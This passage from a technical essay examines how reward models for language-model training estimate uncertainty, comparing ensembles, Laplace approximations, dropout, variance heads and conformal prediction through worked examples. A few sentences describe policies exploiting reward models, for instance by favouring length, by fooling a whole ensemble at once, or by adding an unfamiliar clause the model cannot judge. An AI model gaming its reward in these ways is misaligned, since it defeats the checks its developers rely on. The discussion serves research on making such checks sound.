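where λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction and τ sets the speed of learning. If λ is zero, the error never shrinks. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. With half as many examples as parameters, half of all directions are frozen.

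Training can also leave a model almost unchanged in directions where the data vary only a little. By the time training has removed 99% of the initial error in one direction, it has removed less than 5% in a direction with a hundredth of the variation. Real reward models are not linear, and developers often retrain all their layers, so the features change as well. But *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that training small nonlinear networks left a large subspace of parameters almost unchanged, and that this subspace depended mainly on the input data rather than the labels.

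Developers often add an output layer with random starting weights to a pretrained language model, as in the recipe that *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes. If the starting weight for drafting has a standard deviation of 1 and training doesn't change it, two responses that differ by 2 in drafting get an arbitrary gap in reward with a standard deviation of 2.

Such gaps are useful in an ensemble because they differ from one member to the next. *RewardUQ* penalizes each output head in its ensemble for moving away from its random starting weights, to keep the heads diverse. In a single model, an arbitrary gap can't be distinguished from any other margin.

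Two models that lack the same evidence can therefore have different spreads, one narrow and one wide. In the linear example, the penalised model has the best-estimate weights, so its spread doesn't include the identity's ignorance term. The randomly initialised model is more like a draw from the posterior, so ignorance adds to its spread on average.

However, small weights don't always make a model score two responses equally when it doesn't know which is better. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a problem in which the model confidently prefers the worse response. Every prompt has two responses, described by two features. For all prompts but one, the better response differs from the worse one by (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). Under the true weights, the better response wins by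 the same margin on every prompt.

With 1,000 prompts, that margin is 6.9. If we choose 50 prompts at random for labelling, there is about a 90% chance both that we miss the odd one and that every label favours the better response. In that case, the best fit within a limit on the size of the weights puts all the weight on the first feature. For the odd prompt, this gives a margin of −6.9 instead of 6.9, so the model predicts a 0.999 probability that people prefer the worse response. The two scores are as far apart as they would be if the model were right.

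Das and colleagues measure uncertainty by the length of the feature difference, after shrinking the directions that earlier comparisons have covered. In a simplified version that weights every comparison equally and uses a regularisation constant of 1, the uncertainty is 0.14 for the familiar prompts and 0.87 for the odd one. This measure detects the problem because it uses the features of the labelled pairs.

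Experiments by Razin and colleagues also show no consistent direction. They trained five reward models for the same policy, the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a stronger reward model in place of human annotators. The training sets had the same number of prompts but different shares of comparisons between the policy's own responses, from none to all. As this share rose, the training data became more relevant and the scores for the policy's responses spread more widely, with their variance rising from 0.31 to 0.63. Accuracy on pairs of those responses also rose, from 59% to 66%.

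In another experiment, Razin and colleagues first trained a smaller policy on preferred responses from the reward model's own training set. The variance was about 0.75 whether none or all of the reward model's training comparisons were between the policy's own responses, although accuracy was 57% with none and 70% with all. Their normalisation makes these variances harder to interpret. They scaled each model's scores to have a variance of 1 over all prompts and responses, so a variance of 0.31 means that about 31% of the total lay between responses to the same prompt. The rest lay between prompts, where the zero point is arbitrary.

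### What else changes the spread

Even when the reward model's parameters are fixed, the spread depends on how we sample the responses. Suppose the policy answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores these answers 2 and 0. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.80. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.94 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.47. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the standard deviation to 0.94.

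Developers choose the temperature for practical reasons. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) mixes responses sampled at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 to make the pool of candidates more diverse in a best-of-N demonstration. The spread of such a pool depends partly on the mix of temperatures.

The effect can also reverse at high temperatures. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) discusses reinforcement learning that compares several solutions to the same problem. A low temperature tends to produce similar solutions, which may all be correct, while a temperature that is too high can produce groups in which every solution is wrong. If the reward depends only on correctness, rewards have zero spread in any group that is all correct or all wrong.

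A reward model's spread also depends on which policy wrote the responses. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to score responses from two versions of the language model Llama-3.2-1B. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a base model they had fine-tuned themselves. For one reward model, the variance was 0.50 on responses from their version and 0.26 on responses from the developer's. The other three showed similar drops, though accuracy on the policies' own responses changed by no more than about three percentage points.

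This can happen in an extreme case from their proofs, where a reward model gives one response a score of 1 and all others −1. If the policy produces the response scored 1 with probability q, the variance of the scores is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0.5 and about 0.04 when q is 0.01.

The variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing the rankings, and further training can increase the scale without any new labels. Razin and colleagues also built a reward model by taking their stand-in for human preferences and multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This reduced the variance from 0.26 to 0.11 and left every ranking correct.

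A narrow spread also slows reinforcement learning, much as low preference variance limits DPO updates. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

An eightfold drop in variance doubles this bound. In the experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with little spread improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

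Spurious features such as length can also widen the spread. Suppose that in every training comparison, the better response was longer by one unit for each unit of quality. The labels determine the sum of the model's weights on quality and length, say 2, but not how to divide it between them. A penalty on large weights divides it equally, giving each a weight of 1. If two new responses have the same quality and one is a unit longer, the model favors the longer one by a margin of 1, although a model that ignored length would fit the labels equally well.

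With such a model, allowing longer responses could widen the spread even if their quality stayed the same. If annotators do favour length and the labels establish this clearly, the wide spread involves little epistemic uncertainty about their preferences, and more labels from the same annotators would not narrow it.

### When spread and ignorance rise together

We still have good reason to expect some correlation between spread and epistemic uncertainty. In a linear reward model, doubling the difference between two responses' features doubles both the margin and its standard deviation. Both are zero when the responses are identical.

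Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, separate this distance from the noise in human choices. They study how to order items such as X-ray images using as few comparisons as possible. To a first approximation, their measure of uncertainty about a comparison is

p(1 − p) × standard deviation of the margin

The factor p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part and depends only on the margin. The standard deviation is the epistemic part. It measures the distance between the items, giving less weight to directions that earlier comparisons have covered. The uncertainty in the predicted preference is the product of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.1, this uncertainty is about 0.025 at a margin of 0 and about 0.01 at a margin of 2.

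*ActiveDPO* (2025) extends the idea to neural networks. It replaces the feature difference with the difference between the two scores' gradients, which describe how each score would change if the parameters changed slightly. The result is again a distance, which is larger for pairs unlike those already labelled.

Prompts differ greatly in how varied their responses are. Guo and colleagues found preference variances from near 0 to the maximum of 0.25 in real prompt collections. If some prompts have nearly identical responses and others have responses that differ in every respect, both the spread and the reward model's uncertainty about relative scores will tend to be larger for the prompts with varied responses.

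The two-feature example shows what this correlation depends on. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of directness and drafting among a prompt's responses, and suppose the two features vary independently. The variance of the best-estimate scores is then 4v₁, and the ignorance term is 0.01v₁ + v₂.

| Responses to the prompt | v₁ | v₂ | Variance of the best-estimate scores | Ignorance about relative scores |
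|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Moderately varied | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.01 |
| Very varied | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.04 |
| Varied in directness only | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Varied in drafting only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Among the prompts whose responses vary equally in both features, a wider spread always goes with more ignorance. Of the other two prompts, the one with the wider spread goes with less ignorance. Spread is a useful proxy for ignorance only if familiar and unfamiliar features vary together across prompts.

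This argument supports treating wide spreads, rather than small margins, as a sign of uncertainty. Small margins are the more common measure, but using them ranks near-identical responses among the most uncertain.

The correlation would weaken if we compared only prompts with equally varied responses, because differences in the overall distance between responses would no longer affect both the spread and the uncertainty. It would also weaken as labels accumulate for some features more than others. Comparisons that cover one feature thoroughly reduce the uncertainty about its weight, but the weight and the spread it produces can remain large. In a new domain, responses may differ mainly in features that the training comparisons never covered, as in the last row of the table.

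Some of what the reward model does not know appears in neither column. If all five sampled responses to a prompt are Welsh contracts with the same unfamiliar clause, uncertainty about the clause's value cancels out of every margin between them. It reappears when we compare any of the five with a contract that lacks the clause. So if a policy has learned to add the clause to every response, its samples can have a narrow spread, and the reward model can have little uncertainty about their relative scores, even though it has no evidence that the clause is an improvement.

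## How do ensembles and Laplace approximations estimate uncertainty?

A single reward model gives only one row of the table of parameter settings and responses, but epistemic uncertainty is the variation between rows. An ensemble produces more rows by training several models, or several versions of one part of a model. A Laplace approximation keeps one trained model and calculates how far its parameters could move before it fitted the labels noticeably worse. With either method, we then measure how much the margin between two responses varies across parameter settings.

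### Disagreement about one pair

Suppose five reward models, trained on the same comparisons, give margins of 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.8 between responses A and B. The mean is 0.8 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.66. Four models rank A first and one ranks B first.

The sigmoid function turns the margins into preference probabilities of 0.77, 0.71, 0.80, 0.43 and 0.69. Their variance, 0.018, is the epistemic term in the identity for the variance of a label. The aleatoric term, the average of p(1 − p), is 0.200, so about 8% of the predicted variance is epistemic. More labels could show which margin is closest to the truth, but most of the variance in this pair's label would remain.

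Five ensemble members give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a sample standard deviation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from 0.40 to 1.9. Leaving out the one negative margin would reduce the estimate to 0.28.

### Why margins and not scores

Here are scores that could have produced those margins:

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
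|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −3.2 | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 3.74 | 3.51 | 0.66 |

The scores for A vary more than five times as much as the margins, mainly because each member has its own zero point, which doesn't affect preferences.

Intervals built from separate scores have the same defect. If each score's interval extends one standard deviation either side of its mean, comparing the top of each interval with the bottom of the other puts the margin between −6.45 and 8.05. The interval one standard deviation either side of the mean margin is only 0.14 to 1.46.

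The simplest remedy is to subtract one response's score from the other's within each member before comparing members. With more than two responses, we can subtract each member's average score for the prompt from its individual scores. *RewardUQ* also discourages offsets during training by adding a penalty, which it calls crucial and often overlooked, proportional to the square of the sum of a pair's two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty proportional to 16, while 1 and −1 incur none. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so offsets can reappear on unfamiliar prompts.

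The ten reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* show how large the effect can be. The table compares mean variances of scores on a scale of 1 to 20. Its last column gives the correlation these variances imply between the members' scores for the two responses, assuming that rejected responses have the same score variance as accepted ones.

| Dataset | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the margin | Implied correlation |
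|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The members' scores vary more for reasoning than for chat, but their margins vary about 26 times as much for chat as for reasoning. The small variation in reasoning margins doesn't prove that the ensemble can tell which solution is better. If two solutions differ in one line, their features may be almost identical, which makes both the margin and its variance small.

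### Full models and bootstrapped data

The types of ensemble differ in which parts of the model they duplicate, and so in their cost. For K members:

| Type of ensemble | What differs between members | Passes through the language model per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full models | All the weights | K |
| LoRA adapters | A small addition to each layer, and the output layer | K |
| Heads on a shared backbone | The output heads | 1 |
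| Dropout before the final layer | Which features are switched off | 1 |

The most direct approach is to train K complete reward models with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training comparisons. In *Risk-Aware Alignment*, training one model based on a two-billion-parameter language model took 51 hours on four GPUs. Ten such models would have needed about 510 hours and 90 gigabytes of storage.

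Members can also train on different data. In a bootstrap, each member gets a training set of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original comparisons. Some comparisons appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. A margin that depends on a single comparison can therefore vary a lot between members, while one that depends on a hundred similar comparisons will vary less, because every member trains on many of them.

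Resampling the training data can't make ensemble members disagree about a feature that never varied in it. If no training pair differed in Welsh drafting, no bootstrap sample will contain a pair that does. A penalty on large weights then drives every member's weight on Welsh drafting to zero, so the members agree perfectly about it. Random starting weights can prevent this if training doesn't erase them.

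Ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained language model and are trained on comparisons from the same annotators. If longer answers won nearly every comparison, every member will probably favour length, and their disagreement will not reveal the mistake. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a policy can exploit every member of an ensemble at once.

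### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that each member has to store. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and trains an addition to it:

new weights = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Each ensemble member trains its own output layer and its own B and A matrices throughout the network.

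A LoRA ensemble saves memory and training compute, but not much time when scoring responses, because the adapters change the calculation inside the network and each member needs its own pass. Unlike heads on a frozen network, the members can learn different features. Yang and colleagues report a criticism that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles are too similar, and that training needs an extra term to keep them diverse.

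### Small heads and epistemic neural networks

An ensemble needs much less compute when its members share the whole language model, called the backbone, and only their small output heads are trained. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes the backbone, passes each response through it once, and takes the features at the final token. Several independent heads, each a small neural network, turn these features into scores. The mean of the scores is the reward and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty.

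The "ten reward models" in *Risk-Aware Alignment* are an ensemble of this type. The researchers trained one complete model, attached nine more linear heads, froze the backbone and trained the ten heads for another seven hours. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total. They all use the same features, so the variation among them excludes the differences in features that ten separately trained models could also have.

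When linear heads are trained on frozen features with a penalty on large weights, the training loss has only one minimum. Heads trained on the same comparisons would all eventually reach it and then agree about every pair, even pairs unlike anything in the data.

In *Risk-Aware Alignment*, the heads shared both the features and the training batches, so their disagreement must come from their different starting weights. The learning rate and number of steps suggest that training could move each weight by only about 0.01, no more than the usual size of a random starting weight. Some of the measured variance may therefore reflect unfinished training rather than a lack of labels. In *RewardUQ*, the starting weights influence the result by design, because training penalizes moving away from them.

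*ActiveUltraFeedback* calls its ensemble an epistemic neural network. The term covers any network with an extra random input, the epistemic index, that selects one of many plausible prediction functions. In an ensemble, the index is the head's number. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also uses an ensemble of neural-network heads, on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. In the paper's other reward models, which don't estimate uncertainty, replacing the linear head with a neural network did not improve them.

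An epinet replaces the separate heads with one small network. Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, define its prediction as

prediction = base(x) + learned(features, z) + prior(features, z)

where z is a random vector serving as the index. The prior network has random weights that never change. During training, the learned network can cancel the prior network's effect on familiar inputs, so that predictions there fit the data whatever the value of z. On unfamiliar inputs nothing has taught it to do so, and the prediction still changes with z. To measure uncertainty about a margin, we draw several values of z, score both responses with each value and see how the margin varies.

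The epinet trains alongside the base network, but a stop-gradient operation keeps the epinet's errors from changing the base network's features. The epinet adds little computation because the language model runs only once. But how much the predictions disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how developers design the prior network.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero on each pass. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each random selection, or mask, acts as a different ensemble member. This method needs no extra training and almost no extra memory.

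*RewardUQ* tests a version for DPO models that applies the masks just before the final layer. It calculates the response's implicit reward under each mask, then takes the standard deviation of these rewards. When we compute margins, we should use the same mask for both responses. Otherwise, two identical responses could receive different scores because the masks removed different features.

The earlier example, with weights of 2 for directness and 0 for drafting, shows what this method can miss. The mask drops each feature with probability q and scales the remaining ones up by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average unchanged. For two responses that differ by d₁ in directness and d₂ in drafting,

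variance of the margin = q/(1 − q) · [(2d₁)² + (0 · d₂)²]

With q = 0.1, dropout gives a standard deviation of 0.67 for a difference of 1 in directness, however many comparisons were used to estimate the weight on directness. It gives zero for a difference in drafting, even if no training comparison involved drafting. In this case, dropout assigns uncertainty only to the feature that the model has learned from data.

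Dropout's effect is more complicated in deeper layers, and training with dropout also changes the weights. Still, the formula doesn't include the number of labels, so developers can't assume that the variation measures missing evidence. The choice of q also matters. Felicioni and colleagues kept the value from GPT-2's original training, 0.1, and didn't tune it for their task.

### The Laplace approximation

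A Laplace approximation starts from one trained reward model. Training with a penalty on large weights finds θ_MAP, the most probable weights given the labels and a Gaussian prior. At that point the loss is at a minimum, so moving the weights slightly in any direction changes it approximately as

loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ_MAP) + ½ (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ H (θ − θ_MAP)

Here the loss is the total over all comparisons plus the penalty. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A quadratic loss corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, so the approximate posterior is

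θ | labels ~ N(θ_MAP, H⁻¹)

For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. A curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1, because the weight can move ten times as far before the loss rises by the same amount.

H is difficult to calculate because it is so large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model's full Hessian would still have 4.9 quadrillion entries. Cercola and colleagues therefore calculate the Hessian only for the output layer, whose roughly 512 parameters give about 262,000 entries. They do this after ordinary training, without changing the reward model.

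For a linear output layer, the Hessian has an explicit form:

H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and λI comes from the prior. Each outer product adds curvature along the direction in which that pair's features differed. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, so it falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. A label that the model could already predict almost certainly therefore provides little information about the model's parameters.

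At test time, the standard deviation of a response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). For the margin between two responses, we replace z with d, the difference between their features:

standard deviation of the margin = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

This formula can reproduce the earlier example with directness and drafting. Suppose λ is 1 and the training data contain 940 comparisons, each with a margin of 2, in which the responses differed by 1 in directness and did not differ in drafting. At that margin, w is 0.105. The entry of H for directness is 1 + 940 × 0.105, or about 100, and the entry for drafting stays at 1. Inverting them gives variances of 0.01 and 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in directness and 2 in drafting has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 4), or about 2.

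Rare directions get wide intervals because few comparisons have added curvature to them. In the earlier example, the 400 drafting comparisons raised the entry for drafting from 1 to 101, so its variance fell to about 0.01.

Some researchers, including Das and colleagues, leave out the weights w. These depend on the current margins, so keeping them would require recalculating the whole sum after each update of the reward model. Without them, each new comparison just adds one outer product to H. *RewardUQ* also leaves them out to keep its experiments practical.

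The drawback is that every comparison then counts as equally informative. In the example, the entry for directness would be 941 instead of 100, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.1 to 0.03. A constant multiplier can widen all the intervals, but it can't restore the differences in uncertainty between directions whose data came mostly from close comparisons and those whose data came from lopsided ones.

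### What the last layer leaves out

The standard deviation of a single score can also include uncertainty that cancels out of the margin, as offsets do in an ensemble. Suppose every response to a prompt has the value 10 on a feature for being in Welsh. The feature cancels out of every difference between responses, so comparisons never reduce the variance of its weight from the prior value of 1, and it adds 100 to the variance of every score. If one contract has the value 1 on a drafting feature and another has 0, their scores have standard deviations of 10.05 and 10.00, while the margin between them has a standard deviation of 1.

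A more serious limit is that the last-layer method treats the features as correct. If the backbone represents a sound contract and a void one identically, d is zero, and the reward model predicts a tie with a standard deviation of zero. If the backbone represents an unfamiliar clause as if it were a common one, the method gives it the common clause's narrow interval. Small heads on a frozen backbone have the same limit.

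The method can still be useful despite this limit. Felicioni and colleagues warn that fixed layers can reduce exploration, but a last-layer Laplace approximation gave the best results on all four of their text-moderation tasks. In these tasks, a model chose whether to publish a comment and then received a numerical reward. The researchers retrained all the layers as new data arrived, and kept the features fixed only when estimating uncertainty.

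### Extending Laplace to LoRA weights

Yang and colleagues address part of the problem by including weights from throughout the network. They train a reward model with LoRA and then fit a Gaussian to the LoRA weights. To get from uncertain weights to an uncertain score, they treat the score as approximately linear near the trained weights:

variance of the score = gᵀΣg

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights, and Σ is the covariance of those weights. For a margin, g becomes the difference between the two responses' gradients, as in *ActiveDPO*. Unlike the last-layer formula, this one captures ways training could have changed the features.

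The method needs one trained model, but it is slower than computing a score alone because calculating g requires a backward pass through the network for each response. The Gaussian covers only parameter settings near θ_MAP, so the method misses distant settings that would fit the labels equally well. It also omits uncertainty about the pretrained weights that LoRA leaves fixed. Yang and colleagues applied the method to reward models with 70 million parameters and used the resulting variance to penalise uncertain rewards.

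They also combine Laplace approximations with an ensemble, but their formula leaves out the disagreement between members. They treat the members as independent and divide the sum of their variances by the square of their number. If each of the five models in the opening example had a Laplace variance of 0.1 for its margin, the combined variance would be 0.02, even though the five margins have a sample variance of 0.44. Treating the models as equally plausible would mean adding the average variance within models to the variance between them, which gives about 0.5.

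### Confidence intervals for a linear reward

Classical statistics offers a closely related calculation. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a linear reward to 2,048 fixed features from the language model OPT-1.3B, using comparisons from PRISM. At the same time, they estimate how the reliability of annotators varies with characteristics such as age and education. Their 95% interval for a reward is

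estimated reward ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ / n)

where φ contains the response's features, n is the number of comparisons, and S is an estimated covariance matrix. S has much the same role as H⁻¹, but it also allows for the uncertainty that comes from having to estimate the annotators' reliability.

In simulations with three features and a linear true reward, the intervals contained that reward 92–95% of the time. This supports the formula when its assumptions hold, but it can't show whether OPT's features are adequate for real preferences.

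Liu and colleagues compare two answers by adding the variances of their rewards, arguing that answers from two different language models are independent. But the uncertainty comes from the estimated reward weights, which are the same for both answers, so the errors in the two rewards are not independent. The variance of the difference in reward should be calculated from the difference between the answers' features.

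In the two-feature example, suppose two responses have directness values of 5 and 4, and both have a drafting value of 2. Their scores have standard deviations of 2.06 and 2.04. Adding the variances gives the margin a standard deviation of 2.90, but the correct figure is 0.1 because the uncertainty about drafting cancels.

Wide intervals would help explain one of Liu and colleagues' results. They compared answers from the language models Zephyr and Dolly to 805 prompts, counting a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or only six more wins than losses. In the two examples they print, a pair of film reviews and a pair of Bloody Mary recipes, the intervals have nearly the same width, 2.321 and 2.324. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but we would expect nearly equal widths if uncertainty common to most responses dominated the calculation.

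Liu and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling with the lower end of each interval in place of the estimated reward. They tested four selection rules with five values of N, from 20 to 128, and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. Using the lower end gave better results in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For ordinary best-of-N, the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

These gains are small, and the 20 comparisons reuse the same prompts and sampled answers, so they aren't 20 independent tests. With both the ordinary and the pessimistic rule, the gold reward peaked at N = 40 and was about 17% lower at N = 128. The rules may differ so little because most intervals have similar widths, in which case subtracting them changes few rankings.

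### Heads that predict a variance

Some reward models output both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. This looks like an error bar, but its meaning depends on the training objective. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues learns from numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness. For a rating R, predicted mean μ and predicted standard deviation s, maximum-likelihood training minimises, apart from a constant,

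log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

If annotators rate one kind of response 2 and 4 equally often, the best prediction is a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A thousand more ratings with the same split would leave the standard deviation at 1, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. For an unfamiliar response, the model has to extrapolate both the mean and the standard deviation.

Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score at random from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared error. The average of that error is (R − μ)² + s², which is lowest when s is zero, so training pushes the model to predict no variance. The resulting model was more accurate on RewardBench, but they use the maximum-likelihood version whenever they need an uncertainty estimate. They measure disagreement in their three-model ensemble by the largest gap between rewards.

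*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which learns a mean and standard deviation for each response's reward from pairwise choices, without ratings. PURM treats the two rewards as independent Gaussians, so the margin between them has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². The predicted preference is the average of the sigmoid of this margin, which PURM estimates by random sampling.

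With a mean margin of 2, raising the margin's standard deviation from 0 to 2 lowers the predicted preference from 0.88 to about 0.77. This reduces the loss on labels that contradict the model and increases it on labels that agree, so conflicting labels raise the predicted variance. But a fixed margin of 1.23 also predicts a preference of 0.77. The labels for one pair fit a larger, variable margin and a smaller, fixed one equally well, so the model can only separate them through patterns across many pairs.

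Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses in the data, rather than by the standard deviation itself. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if the means are equal and 0.61 if they differ by 2.

This measure depends on a response's mean score as well as its predicted variance. Suppose three other responses have means of −2, 0 and 2, and every response has a standard deviation of 1. A response with a mean of 0 has an average overlap of 0.74, while one with a mean of 4 has 0.25. The higher-scoring response therefore counts as more certain, although both have the same predicted variance. As with small margins, the measure counts closeness to other scores as uncertainty. Most of the other responses also answer different prompts, and the zero point of the scores is arbitrary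 for each prompt.

To test for aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models, which requires about five times as much compute, didn't show this pattern. This may not be a fault, because an ensemble is supposed to measure disagreement between models, and with enough contradictory labels, all the models can be confident that preferences are evenly split.

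Sun and colleagues also claim that PURM detects epistemic uncertainty. Its average overlap was higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on general chat, while the ensemble's uncertainty hardly differed across these datasets. However, they measured overlap within each dataset, so similar responses with similar scores could produce high overlap even if the model had little epistemic uncertainty. For the ensemble, they took the standard deviation of the raw scores, which also reflects differences between the members' zero points. If those differences were large, they could have hidden any change in how much the margins varied between members.

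## What does conformal prediction guarantee about preferences?

Ensembles and Laplace approximations give intervals that depend on assumptions about the model, such as a prior or fixed features. Conformal prediction avoids these assumptions. It uses separate labelled examples to turn any trained model's outputs into prediction sets that contain the true label with a chosen average frequency, called the coverage. For a comparison between two responses, a prediction set can contain "first preferred", "second preferred", both labels or neither.

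### From 99 comparisons to a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction. To apply it to a reward model with a target coverage of 90%, we set aside 99 labelled comparisons that played no part in training. For each one we calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the label surprises the model:

nonconformity = 1 − p(observed label)

We then take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. The prediction set for a new pair contains every label whose nonconformity score is at most the threshold.

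Suppose the threshold is 0.78. If the reward model gives the first response a 0.90 probability of winning, the two labels have nonconformity scores of 0.10 and 0.90, so the set contains only "first preferred". If the probability is 0.65, the scores are 0.35 and 0.65, so the set contains both labels.

The method works if the 99 comparisons and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new pair's nonconformity is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, write the guarantee as

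P(new label is in the new pair's set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted miss rate, here 0.1. The guarantee holds for any reward model, however poor. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has 100% coverage, because all its sets contain both labels.

The probability is an average over new pairs and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration comparisons and no tied scores, the true coverage varies between sets, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

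Coverage can also vary between prompts. If 95% of comparisons are about chat and have 92% coverage, and the other 5% are about Welsh contracts and have 52% coverage, the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data, although some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized".

Developers can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, but each group then needs its own labelled comparisons. With only eight labelled contract comparisons, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is therefore set to infinity, and the prediction set for every pair of contracts includes both possible labels.

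### Disagreement and ignorance in one set

With a threshold of 0.78, a pair gets both labels when the predicted preference is between 0.22 and 0.78, that is, when the margin is smaller than about 1.27. With this nonconformity score, a pair therefore counts as uncertain when its margin is small, and calibration sets the cutoff.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. With predictions of 0.5, the sets for the goldfish poems and the Welsh contracts both contain two labels. But an arbitrary margin of 4 between two contracts gives a set with only one label.

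Coverage also depends on how developers combine annotators' judgements. If 75 of 100 people prefer the first response, a majority vote records only "first preferred". A set containing only that label covers the vote, but only 75% of the individual judgements. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on diagnoses of skin conditions, about which experts often disagreed. Sets calibrated to cover 72% of voted labels fell short of that coverage by 10% on average when compared with the experts' own annotations.

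Stutz and colleagues draw several labels for each calibration example from the distribution of expert opinions. Labels for the same example are related, so the usual proof no longer applies. They therefore calculate a p-value for each candidate label, roughly the share of calibration labels that fit the model no better, and average it over the repeated draws. The chance that the correct label's averaged p-value is at or below α can be as high as 2α, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% when α is 10%.

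*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 90% guarantee by using e-values, nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 for the true label. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so by Markov's inequality the average for the true label has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. The difference may be small in practice, since Daheim and Gurevych note in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) that the p-value method often reaches 1 − α coverage anyway.

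### Why coverage cannot validate ranking spread

Conformal prediction can also produce intervals for numerical targets, such as the gold reward from a stronger reward model. We could divide each calibration error by the prompt's ranking spread, find the value that 90% of these ratios fall at or below, and extend each new interval that many spreads on either side of the prediction. The intervals would have 90% coverage even if ranking spread were unrelated to the errors.

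In this hypothetical example, a reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. The table compares three scales, each calibrated on a large sample.

| Scale | Half-width, accurate prompts | Half-width, inaccurate prompts | Average half-width | Coverage, accurate prompts | Coverage, inaccurate prompts | Overall coverage |
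|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size of the errors | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.06 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same for every prompt | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
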